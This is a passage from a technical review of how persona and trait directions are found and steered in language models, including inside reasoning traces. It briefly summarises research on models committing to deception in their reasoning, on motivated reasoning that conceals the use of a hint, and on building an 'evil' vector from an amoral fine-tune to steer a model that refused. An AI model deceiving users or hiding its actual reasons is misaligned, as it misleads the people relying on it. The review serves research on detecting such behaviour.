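A good fit on the training characters would be weak evidence. Ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals per trait, so after averaging there are far fewer data points than weights, and the regression can fit almost anything. In a more convincing test, Frising and Balcells projected activations for personality adjectives, which were not part of the training material, onto the directions. The adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait separated cleanly, best in the middle to late layers. The five directions were also nearly perpendicular to one another.

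Steering went less well. The model had to pick the five statements that best described it from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Steering with a direction fitted to activations averaged over the prompt moved its choices steadily from one kind to the other. A direction fitted to the prompt's last token didn't steer reliably, even though this was the type of direction that had separated the adjectives. When the prompt included a description of an extravert, steering had no visible effect, and answers to open-ended questions barely changed.

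The best direction for detecting a persona in a trace may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose extraversion *s* changes only the first number in an activation, while the length of the response, *n*, adds equally to both, so the activation is (*s* + *n*, *n*). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers *s* exactly, and its direction is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation has the same effect as raising *s* by 2 and lowering *n* by 1, so it also makes responses shorter. If length is balanced across the two groups, a difference in means gives (1, 0), which changes extraversion alone but measures it less accurately, because length affects the projection.

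### Finding features without labels

Sparse autoencoders, which Lu and colleagues mention as an unsupervised alternative, don't need a list of traits or roles. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. It turns each activation *a* into a list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, none of them negative, and rebuilds it as the sum of each strength times its direction *d*ᵢ. In the standard version, training minimises

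‖*a* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is three of the first plus four of the second, for a total strength of 7. It is also five of the third, for a total strength of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but training penalises total strength, so it favours the second. If sceptical passages often produce activations along (0.6, 0.8), the dictionary can acquire a feature for them without anyone specifying scepticism in advance.

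The features come without names. To describe one, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest, and a person or a language model writes down what the passages have in common. A good check is whether someone with only the description can predict where the feature will be strong in new text. The surprise feature that Kim and colleagues amplified was labelled in roughly this way. However, a description can easily claim more than the passages support. If the strongest passages all contain "Oh!", then "surprise", "realising a mistake" and "the word Oh" all fit, and the passages alone may not be enough to tell which is right.

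### How separate are the directions?

Feng and colleagues call their trait vectors "approximately orthogonal", but some of their own figures are hard to square with this:

| Pair of vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | +0.751 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |
| Outgoing and careless | +0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | +0.601 |

Each pair comes from two different Big Five traits, which should be independent if the vectors were orthogonal. A cosine of 0.751 is an angle of about 41 degrees. Moving an activation 10 units along "calm" also moves it 7.5 units along "dependable", so a passage's high scores on both are not two separate pieces of evidence.

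Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. Alternatively, these vectors may share a component for behaving like a good assistant. Calm and conscientious are at the same end of Lu and colleagues' first trait component. Frising and Balcells may have found cleaner axes because a regression can cancel out what traits have in common, as the probe in the example cancelled out length. But the two teams also used different models and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether regression made the difference.

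The overlap has a smaller effect on behaviour than expected from the cosines. Steering with the "nervous" vector at α = 2 raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. Steering with "inventive" and "nervous" together gave nearly the same score on each trait as steering with that trait's vector alone.

Other pairs of traits often combine less neatly. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B with every pair from a list of 19 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. Both traits came through in 64 of the 171 pairs. One trait dominated in 67 pairs, and in the other 40 both scored more than 20 points below their best scores alone. They used a steering strength of 2.5 for each trait, compared with 1 in the test with "inventive" and "nervous", which may account for part of the difference.

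In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked at individual entries in the activation instead of directions. They gave three chat models statements that did or didn't fit one of 14 personas: five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political positions. They recorded the activation at each statement's last token, then used a search method called Deep Scan to find the entries with the most unusual values when a statement fitted the persona.

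In the last layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the five ethical theories had 719 of the 4,096 entries in common, or 17.6%. The four political positions shared 9.4% and the five personality traits 7.6%. At most 1.4% of entries were unique to one ethical theory, compared with up to 5.5% for one political position. This makes moral nihilism and utilitarianism look more entangled than conservatism and liberalism, but vectors can share entries without sharing a direction. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two entries and are perpendicular.

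When Deep Scan was used to separate agreeable statements from ones that didn't fit the trait, over 99% of its selections were correct, but only 42% were correct when the other statements fitted the other four personality traits. Some personas did better on this harder task, including neuroticism at 90%. Distinguishing a trait from its absence is clearly easier than distinguishing it from other traits, and a reasoning trace with several personas requires distinguishing between traits.

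### Which layers separate personas?

Cintas and colleagues found the largest differences in activations in the final third of the layers. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the distance between activations for statements that fitted a personality trait and activations for those that didn't grew from about 0.4 near the start to about 27 at the end. These distances exaggerate the change, because activations tend to be larger in later layers.

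The team also reports a silhouette score, which compares the gap between two groups with the spread within them. It is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. For the five personality traits, it was between 0.50 and 0.64 in the early layers and rose to about 0.8 in the last layer. The model has done little processing by the early layers, so the separation there probably comes largely from the words in the statements. The later layers increase the separation, but by less than the raw distances suggest.

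Steering tends to work best somewhat before the last layer. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 20 was most often the best for Qwen3-8B and layer 15 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Searching only the last layer could therefore reveal well-separated personas but miss the layer where steering has the most effect.

### When do the directions appear?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the persona-vector pipeline to 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. A model at this stage continues text and hasn't been trained to follow system prompts, so they described a character in the third person, such as someone named Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the story. The pipeline found working vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, since the method can't find a vector until the model writes coherent sentences.

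The traits emerged at different times during training. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could still steer the finished chat model, so more than one direction can evidently push a model towards the same trait. Different ways of eliciting a trait also produced vectors that emphasised different aspects of it.

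Lu and colleagues gave Gemma's base model, which hadn't yet had chat training, role-play responses that the chat model had written. The first three components of the two models' role spaces had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This fits the idea that the chat model's characters come from pretraining. But the base model only read the responses, so the result also shows that a model can have very similar persona directions for text it didn't write.

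### Traits that are always on, and traits a model refuses

Most studies choose traits that are easy to see. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits from therapy, teaching, AI agent work and general style. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and intractable otherwise. The table gives the number of traits in each group.

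| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering most strongly affected exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and impoliteness. All nine agentic traits, including resourceful, adaptable and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. These traits resemble the qualities that judges attribute to planners and problem-solvers in reasoning traces. If a model shows a trait nearly all the time, that trait's direction may not help much to distinguish one part of a trace from another.

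"Evil" is listed separately for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to produce evil responses, so the pipeline had no activations from such responses to subtract from. Zeng and colleagues then built the vector in a third-party version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The original's evil score reached 62 at the best layer. When it still refused, it often formed the refusal in its chain of thought. The original model therefore already had a usable direction for evil, even though the pipeline could not elicit the responses needed to find it.

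The audit lacks some important controls. The team did not steer with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did run random and shuffled controls for their four traits.

### What each method can miss

| Method | What researchers supply | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
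| Difference in means | Prompts for a trait and its opposite | The two sets of responses differ only in the trait | Traits that the model refuses to act out |
| Role vectors and principal components | A list of characters | The list covers the main ways in which characters differ | Small differences between similar roles |
| Regression probe | Examples with trait scores | Scores change in proportion to the projection | Directions that change behaviour but add little to prediction |
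| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations | Each activation is a sum of a few features | A persona spread thinly over many features |
| Deep Scan | Statements that do and don't fit a persona | Personas show up in individual entries | A direction that changes many entries slightly |

A difference in means is the natural first choice for a named trait because it takes little compute and its vectors can often be used to steer the model. A probe makes better use of graded labels, and a sparse autoencoder is the only one of the five methods that could find a persona nobody had thought to look for. Similar directions from two methods with different weaknesses are better evidence than a high score from either one.

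In all of these studies, a prompt or a statement set the persona in advance, and that persona was supposed to last for the whole text, so there was no need to identify where one persona stopped and another began. In a reasoning trace, personas appear without being prompted and may change every few sentences. Averaging activations over all the tokens would blend them. For example, if a proposer at (5, 0) and an objector at (2, 6) each produced half the text, the average would be (3.5, 3), which matches neither. Lu and colleagues also chose models without reasoning training and switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so their map of roles describes how models speak to users, not how they reason beforehand.

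## Do directions found in ordinary answers still work inside a chain of thought?

Most trait vectors come from finished answers that a default assistant gives to a user. Projecting a reasoning trace onto them assumes that a trait affects the activations in the same way while the model is still working on a problem. This may not hold, because traces are less polished than answers, with fragments, false starts and frequent uses of "wait". A phrase such as "that's wrong" may rebuke the user in an answer, but in a trace it usually corrects the model's own algebra. A passage late in a trace also follows thousands of tokens of reasoning, while the answers used to build a trait vector follow little more than a system prompt and a question.

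### Where to take the measurement

A reasoning model's text has a fixed order: the prompt, the trace, a marker that ends the trace, and the answer. Researchers can record activations at any of these points, and they measure something different at each.

| Position | What the activations can reflect | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | What the model is set to do before it writes anything | The prompt's instructions, which the model may not follow |
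| Tokens of the trace | What the model is doing in that passage | Typical words such as "wait", and the subject of the problem |
| End of the trace | Where the reasoning has led | One activation has to stand for every voice in the trace |
| Tokens of the answer | How the model presents itself to the user | The polished style of answers |

Researchers usually compute trait vectors from activations averaged over the response. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of each vector, from the average over the prompt, the prompt's last token and the average over the response, but uses only the response average in its experiments. Zeng and colleagues add the vector at every step of generation, so a judge's score for the resulting text doesn't show at which tokens adding it made a difference.

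Even within an answer, it matters which token a direction is taken from. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares sycophancy directions from different tokens of Llama 3.3 70B's responses and finds that the end-of-response token gives the most stable one. This makes sense for sycophancy, which is a property of a whole response. But if a persona appears for three sentences in the middle of a trace, researchers have to measure it there.

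### Directions taken from the reasoning itself

One way around the problem is to build the directions from traces. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller Qwen and Llama models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They generated traces for 500 tasks in ten categories, from verbal logic to probability. GPT-4o then split each trace into passages and gave each one of six labels: initialising, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking (abandoning the current approach for another).

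In an R1 trace about a riddle (what has cities but no houses?), GPT-4o labelled "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty and a sentence starting "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking.

For each behaviour, the team averaged the activations over up to ten tokens per passage, including the token just before the passage. The model predicts the passage's first word from that earlier token's activation, which may therefore contain the decision to change course. The team then subtracted the average over the full dataset, so the result contrasts backtracking with everything else rather than a trait with its opposite.

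To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token predictions. They ignored early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's internal codes for single tokens, since a vector there would mostly represent a word. They chose layer 12 for every behaviour in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layers 24 to 29 in the larger Qwen model.

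They then steered the models on 50 new tasks. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the share of the trace that showed each behaviour, and subtracting them reduced it. On a problem about the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, the unsteered model recalled that a deck has 52 cards and 13 hearts. When steered with the "adding knowledge" vector, it also listed the four suits and worked out that 39 cards aren't hearts.

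Most of the vectors had low cosine similarities with one another, although uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately. The steering results are better evidence of separate directions than these low similarities, because unrelated vectors in such a large space are often nearly perpendicular. The vectors are also somewhat noisy, because GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or marked one that wasn't there. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce noise in such vectors by keeping only the passage boundaries it classes as stable and removing the part of each activation that reflects the problem's content.

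These directions all correspond to activities rather than characters. Venhoff and colleagues didn't test whether backtracking comes with a critic's other traits, such as low agreeableness.

Searches with sparse autoencoders have also found features for activities. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) searched the 65,536 features of an autoencoder for a distilled R1 model. They chose ten words much more frequent in R1's traces than in written solutions, then ranked features by how strongly they respond around those words. They judged 46 of the top 200 to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying one of the uncertainty features raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, but this is only four more correct answers out of 30, so chance could account for much of the gain. Amplifying the same feature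 added 1.8 points on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. A search that starts from ten words will miss any persona that those words don't mark.

An apparently self-critical voice may sometimes be low confidence in the latest answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes steering a model just after it proposes an answer in its reasoning trace. Steering towards confidence made the model less likely to recover from a wrong answer, and steering away from it made recovery slightly more likely. If confidence affects how readily a model reconsiders its answers, a reader might infer a sceptical persona whenever confidence drops.

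*The Point of No Return* (2026) studies deception, which is closer to a character trait. It looks for the sentence in a trace where a model commits to deceiving someone, such as concluding that a financial adviser should recommend the option with the higher commission. It then subtracts the average activation over deceptive commitment sentences from the average over honest ones. The vectors come from selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than from the whole residual stream. The method still shows how researchers could build a trait direction from single sentences of reasoning.

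### The same information comes and goes

Some of the clearest evidence that location matters comes from work on motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts an answer for one reason but gives other reasons for it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours option A. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it would have picked that option anyway, and resistant if it kept its original answer. They excluded traces that mentioned the hint from their analysis.

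They trained probes to recover the hinted option from the activations at different points in the trace. For example, when Qwen-3-8B answered general-knowledge questions, a probe at layer 20 was right 99% of the time at the start of the trace. Its accuracy fell almost to chance (25%) towards the middle and rose to 95% near the end.

The model may still be able to use the hint at the low point, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens without keeping a copy of the hint in every activation. The same could be true of a persona. If a prompt sets up a sceptical character, the trait might be readable before the trace and in the answer but hard to find in between, while the model is doing arithmetic.

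Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether probes could predict motivated reasoning before the trace began. Across models, benchmarks and types of hint, the probes had an AUC (also written AUROC) between 0.65 and 0.82. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes applied after the trace distinguished motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano did from reading the whole trace. But these probes were non-linear, so their success doesn't show that a single direction would have been enough.

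A probe applied at the end of the prompt may also detect only a tendency that later reasoning can change. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models along directions that predicted the answer before any reasoning. This changed the final answer more often than steering along perpendicular directions, but in a reasoning model, both kinds of steering rarely changed it. A long trace may give the model more chances to move away from its initial answer, and a persona detected in the prompt could change in the same way.

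A small informal experiment compares the two ends of the trace more directly. The experimenter fine-tuned a distilled Llama model to write useless reasoning followed by a correct answer, then computed vectors from the differences between its activations and the original model's at the start of the trace and just after it. Subtracting the vector from the start made the reasoning more coherent. Subtracting the one from just after the trace made the answer less helpful, perhaps because the model now relied more on its useless reasoning. These nearly opposite effects are a reason to check which position a vector comes from, but the evidence is weak because the experiment took only a few days, used one artificially damaged model, and produced some steered text that broke down into repetition.

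### Directions that move with the context

A trait may also have different directions in different personas. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, extracts trait vectors in the usual way, but while the model plays other personas. The same trait, such as assertiveness, was represented differently depending on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also correlated with differences in how well steering and probes worked. According to the paper, both methods may get worse the further a model moves from its usual assistant persona.

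If the critic in a trace is a different character from the assistant, the assistant's vector for disagreeableness may be the wrong one for detecting it. Using the assistant's vectors to look for personas would then work worst when the simulated-speaker account is right.

Some directions keep working across personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, and found a preference vector that followed the model's preferences as they changed across prompts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how, in the default assistant, this vector is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but becomes strongly active for phishing when the model plays an evil persona. So a single direction represents what the current character likes.

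These findings are less contradictory than they look, because a vector can turn a long way and still be useful. Suppose two groups of segments differ by *d* standard deviations along a trait's true direction, and the random variation is equal in all directions. A vector with cosine *c* to the true direction then sees a difference of only *cd*. If the variation follows a bell curve, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(*cd* / √2)

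where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the result for an obvious trait (*d* = 3) and a subtle one (*d* = 1).

| Cosine with the true direction | Angle | AUC, obvious trait | AUC, subtle trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a persona's direction inside a chain of thought were 60 degrees away from the vector found in ordinary answers, that vector would still detect a theatrical villain fairly reliably. It would be much less useful for telling a mildly sceptical verifier from a mildly trusting planner, which is closer to the distinctions researchers need to make in a trace.

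### Encodings that change as the trace goes on

Representations can also drift within one trace. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied QwQ-32B on a puzzle about rearranging blocks. In the "mystery" version, unrelated words replace the names of the moves and relations; "pick up" might become "attack", for example. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the mystery ones, for which successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

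The team prepared fifteen sets of substitute names and recorded the activations for each move every 200 tokens. If the model was learning what "attack" meant in the puzzle, its encoding of the word should have come to resemble its encodings of the other substitutes for "pick up". The similarity between encodings of different names for the same move did rise until about 7,000 tokens into the trace and then levelled off, while the encodings of different moves grew further apart.

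The new encodings also helped the model solve puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues took encodings from late in the traces of solved puzzles and blended them into the activations early in traces on other puzzles. From about layer 20 onwards, this improved accuracy more than blending in random vectors, and encodings averaged over all the sets of names worked best. The average gain was modest, but gains reached about ten percentage points for some sets. In early layers even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the words' misleading everyday meanings.

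The experiment suggests how a fixed trait vector could mislead researchers, though it covers only word meanings in one model and one puzzle and doesn't show that trait directions drift in the same way. A hostility vector found in ordinary chat might respond to "attack" at the start of a trace and stop responding once the model uses the word to mean lifting a block. The projection would fall steadily, and a researcher might conclude that the model's persona had become less hostile.

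The drift also occurs without reasoning training. When QwQ's base model read the same traces, its encodings changed in much the same way, though slightly more slowly. Long context alone seems to be enough to cause the drift. Testing a vector on chat responses of a few hundred tokens would therefore be a poor way to predict whether it still works 10,000 tokens into a trace.

### Evidence that ordinary vectors do transfer

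Vectors built from other text may still be useful in a trace. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, including the poles of the Big Five traits, from about two million synthetic stories in five languages and ten genres. Each pair of stories shared a setting and differed in the concept. The genres included diaries and monologues, which are perhaps the closest ordinary writing comes to private reasoning. When the team left one genre out while building the vectors, the median AUC on stories of that genre was still at least 0.999.

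Format also made little difference to the vectors. When the same story appeared as raw text, as a user's message or as the assistant's reply, average cosine similarities were between about 0.92 and 0.97. But because only the format changed, we can't conclude from this that a trait has the same vector in a polished story and in half-finished algebra.

Scherbakov and colleagues then applied the vectors to Qwen3-8B's reasoning on MATH-500 and found that correct and incorrect traces differed in their uncertainty features. So vectors from stories do detect something meaningful in thinking tokens. Uncertainty is probably an easy case, because a struggling model tends to write "maybe" and "I'm not sure". A trait such as agreeableness has fewer telltale words when the model isn't talking to anyone.

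*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which studies how emotion steering affects choices about risk, gives some further support. In Qwen3-4B, steering only the thinking tokens changed some details compared with steering all tokens, but it didn't reliably reduce the overall effect on the model's choices. An emotion direction can evidently influence a decision through the trace. However, this was an initial comparison at a single, fairly high steering strength, and we can't tell from it whether unsteered traces vary along the same direction.

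The origin of these directions affects how much transfer we should expect. If reasoning training creates new directions, we have little reason to expect vectors from ordinary text to match them. Galichin and colleagues report that their reasoning features are absent from base models. But Kharlapenko and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ward and colleagues that found reasoning training repurposes directions the base model already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title. Its experiments steer base models with vectors for categories of reasoning, and a small network sets the vectors' strength. For Qwen2.5-14B on school mathematics problems, 65% of the steered positions involved restating the problem and 35% "metacognitive markers". Both are again activities, so the dispute leaves open whether anything like a character carries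 over.

### Why a negative result is hard to read

If a researcher projects a trace onto a disagreeableness vector taken from an assistant's ordinary answers and finds no difference between the critic's segments and the planner's, the critic may have no counterpart in the model's activations. But the same result could occur if a different direction represents the trait in the chain of thought, if the trait is readable only at tokens the researcher didn't measure, or if the judge misplaced the segment boundaries.

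A failed steering test is ambiguous too, because a vector that fails on one benchmark may work on another. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to steer models to mention in their traces that a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's suggestion, pointed to a particular answer. Steering Gemma-3 12B raised the share of traces that mentioned the professor's suggestion by 26 percentage points on one benchmark but only 6 on another. The results depended far more on the benchmark used to test a vector than on the one used to build it. For Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on two benchmarks had no benefit on the benchmarks they came from but did work on a third.

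Across four types of cue on the GPQA science benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between how well a probe detected an admission and how well steering produced one.

Researchers could reduce the ambiguity with a positive control, instructing the model to reason in an openly quarrelsome voice and checking whether the fixed vector detects the quarrelsomeness in the trace. If the vector misses it, the same vector's failure to detect a naturally occurring critic is uninformative. A successful control makes a negative result for the critic more informative, though only if the critic's voice is about as strong as the instructed one. Researchers could also train a new probe on the trace itself. If the new probe succeeds where the fixed vector fails, the segments differ, though not necessarily in the trait.

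### The comparison that is missing

The direct way to settle this is to build each trait vector twice from the same responses, once from the thinking tokens and once from the answer tokens, and compare the two. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison. Herrmann and colleagues, for example, apply their persona vectors to the trace but take them only from tokens after it.

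Measuring the angle between the two vectors would require some care. Scherbakov and colleagues found that with eight stories for each pole, two independently built vectors for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, even though each already sorted new stories well. With 128 stories the cosine was above 0.9. A low cosine between a thinking vector and an answer vector could therefore come from having too few examples. If the errors in the two vectors are independent, a rough correction is

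true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(*r*ₜ *r*ₐ)

Here *r*ₜ is the cosine between two thinking vectors built from separate samples of the same size, and *r*ₐ is the same cosine for two answer vectors. If the observed cosine is 0.40, *r*ₜ is 0.45 and *r*ₐ is 0.90, the corrected value is about 0.63. This would mean the thinking and answer directions are related but not interchangeable.

The more practical test is how well each vector predicts trait ratings. Researchers would use both vectors to score new thinking segments that have independent trait ratings. If the answer vector predicted those ratings nearly as well as the thinking vector, they could keep using answer vectors in traces, whatever the angle between the two.

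Finding suitable traces might be the hardest part. A system prompt that asks for rudeness may produce a rude answer after a courteous trace in which the model plans how to be rude. The thinking vector would then represent planning to be rude, so a judge would have to rate the trace and the answer separately. Petrova and Burden report a mismatch of this sort in *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*. When prompts told models to maximise profit and the models recommended harmful products, a persona direction at a middle layer carried the decision, while the chain of thought expressed the values from the prompt.

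## Do traces with more apparent voices activate more varied internal features?

Kim and colleagues looked for the perspectives they describe inside a model by counting sparse autoencoder features rather than using trait vectors. They reasoned that if a trace really brings in several characters with different personalities and expertise, the model should use a wider range of features for personality and expertise while writing it.

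Kim and colleagues ran this analysis on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Their autoencoder has 32,768 features and works on the residual stream at layer 15. It comes from OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* collection, which has versions trained on web text, on reasoning traces and on an equal mix of the two. They used the web-text version.

### How they chose the "Oh!" feature

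The researchers first looked for a feature that would make the model's reasoning more conversational. For each of the 32,768 features, they collected about 50 passages of web text in which it was active. A small judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, classified each passage as either part of a conversation or one person's thoughts. A feature's conversation ratio is the share of its passages that were classified as conversation.

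They kept features with a ratio above 50% that also tended to be active within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they picked feature 30939, which responds to words like "Oh!" and which another judge model summarised as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". They justify the choice with research on human conversation, where expressions of surprise often signal a change of perspective.

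The feature's conversation ratio of 65.7% is in the 99th percentile, but about a third of its passages were not conversational, and "Oh!" can also mark a realisation in a monologue.

Feature 30939 is normally active on 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,250, but Kim and colleagues steered along its direction at layer 15 on every token the model generated.

### What steering did to the reasoning

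The test used 1,024 Countdown number puzzles. Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of them. It solved 54.8% at a steering strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. Strengths of +15 and −15 lowered accuracy, so the team left them out of the analysis.

A judge model also counted behaviours in the traces. The table shows how the average count per trace changed compared with no steering.

| Behaviour | Steering at +10 | Steering at −10 |
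|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Setting subgoals | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| Working backwards from the target | +0.81 | −0.35 |

Only the first four rows control for trace length. The largest change by far is in verification, where the model compares a result with the target number. A trace in which the model tries more sums will contain more of these comparisons.

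In one published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a single short paragraph and used 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which it had not been given. With steering at +10, it wrote a long trace full of "Wait" and "Another idea", and after many failures it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. The steered trace looks like ordinary R1 reasoning, while the unsteered one looks like a hurried written solution. If these two traces are typical, amplifying the feature may have switched the model into a longer search, which may have raised accuracy.

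Kim and colleagues tried to separate the ways steering improves accuracy. In their statistical model, the estimated effect is 0.066 through the cognitive behaviours in the table's last four rows and 0.228 through a direct path, which is about 78% of the total. They interpret the direct path as a sign that conversational features help the model explore solutions more effectively. But "direct" means only that the measured behaviours don't account for this part of the effect, so it could include the effects of anything else that changed.

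Conversational wording doesn't always accompany better reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the most active features of another distilled R1 model while it was reasoning. The model's continuations became longer and contained more signs of reflection but were less informative.

### Is the effect specific to conversation?

Almost any strong change to a model's activations might disrupt an unhelpful pattern in its output, so Kim and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen features. They sampled 300 conversational and 300 non-conversational features and tested each on 16 puzzles. Accuracy was on average 4.2 percentage points higher with the conversational features than with the non-conversational ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Steering with feature 30939 gave much higher accuracy than either group.

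This is useful evidence that the type of feature matters, but the conversational features also had to be active near the start of sentences, and the non-conversational ones did not. Words at the start of a sentence, such as "so", "but" and "now", often determine the sentence's role. A fairer control would use non-conversational features that are also active near the start of sentences.

Given the small gap, feature 30939 is unusual because it raised accuracy by 27.7 points. Being conversational can't fully explain that gain, so most of it must come from something more specific to surprise or to this one direction.

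### Coverage and entropy

To measure how varied a trace's features are, Kim and colleagues used two numbers. Coverage is the number of different features in a category that are active at least once in the trace. Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread over those features. If *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of all the activity in the category, counted in tokens, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

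Suppose one trace activates three personality features, the first on 8 tokens and the other two on 1 token each. A second trace activates two features, on 5 tokens each.

| Trace | Token counts | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Second | 5, 5 | 2 | 0.69 |

The first trace has wider coverage but lower entropy, because one feature dominates it. (The formula in the paper has raw token counts in place of shares. This would give the second trace an entropy of about −16, so it is probably a slip in the notation.)

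Steering at +10 raised both measures in both categories:

| Category | Features in category | Change in coverage | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality-related | 5,455 | +316 | +0.262 |
| Expertise-related | 15,436 | +391 | +0.096 |

These figures come from regressions that compare traces on the same puzzle and control for the logarithm of trace length. The confidence intervals exclude zero by a wide margin. If entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, the increases are equivalent to spreading activity evenly over 30% more personality features and 10% more expertise features.

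Relative to category size, coverage rises more than twice as much for personality features (58 per thousand) as for features in the other category (25 per thousand). This fits the idea that steering brings out personality in particular. However, the judge put many features in neither category, and Kim and colleagues give no result for those. If coverage of those features also rose by about 58 per thousand, the effect would not be specific to personality.

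*Thinking vs. NoThinking* reports what looks like the opposite pattern. In its distilled model, reasoning relied on sparse, high-intensity features, while answering without reasoning produced a more diffuse pattern. Both findings can be true, because a model can rely on a few strong features at each step and still use many different ones over a long trace. The rise in coverage therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model's activations are more diverse at each step.

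### How much of the rise could be length?

Longer traces have higher coverage even if nothing else about them changes. Imagine 1,000 features that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being active at any token. The expected coverage after *n* tokens is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

This gives 95 features after 100 tokens, 181 after 200 and 798 after 1,600.

Kim and colleagues control for length, but they assume that each doubling of length adds the same number of features. In the example, going from 100 to 200 tokens adds 86. A regression fitted to such short traces would predict 258 more features after three further doublings, to 1,600 tokens, but the real increase is 617. If all the steered traces were long and all the unsteered ones short, the regression would attribute the other 359 to steering, although length had caused them all. A regression fitted to long traces would overestimate the effect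 of length and hide part of a real difference.

The published example suggests that steered and unsteered traces may differ a lot in length, and this kind of control is least reliable when they do. Length also affects entropy, though less severely, because a trace with only ten feature activations can't spread them over more than ten features. Comparing the same number of tokens from every trace would avoid most of the problem.

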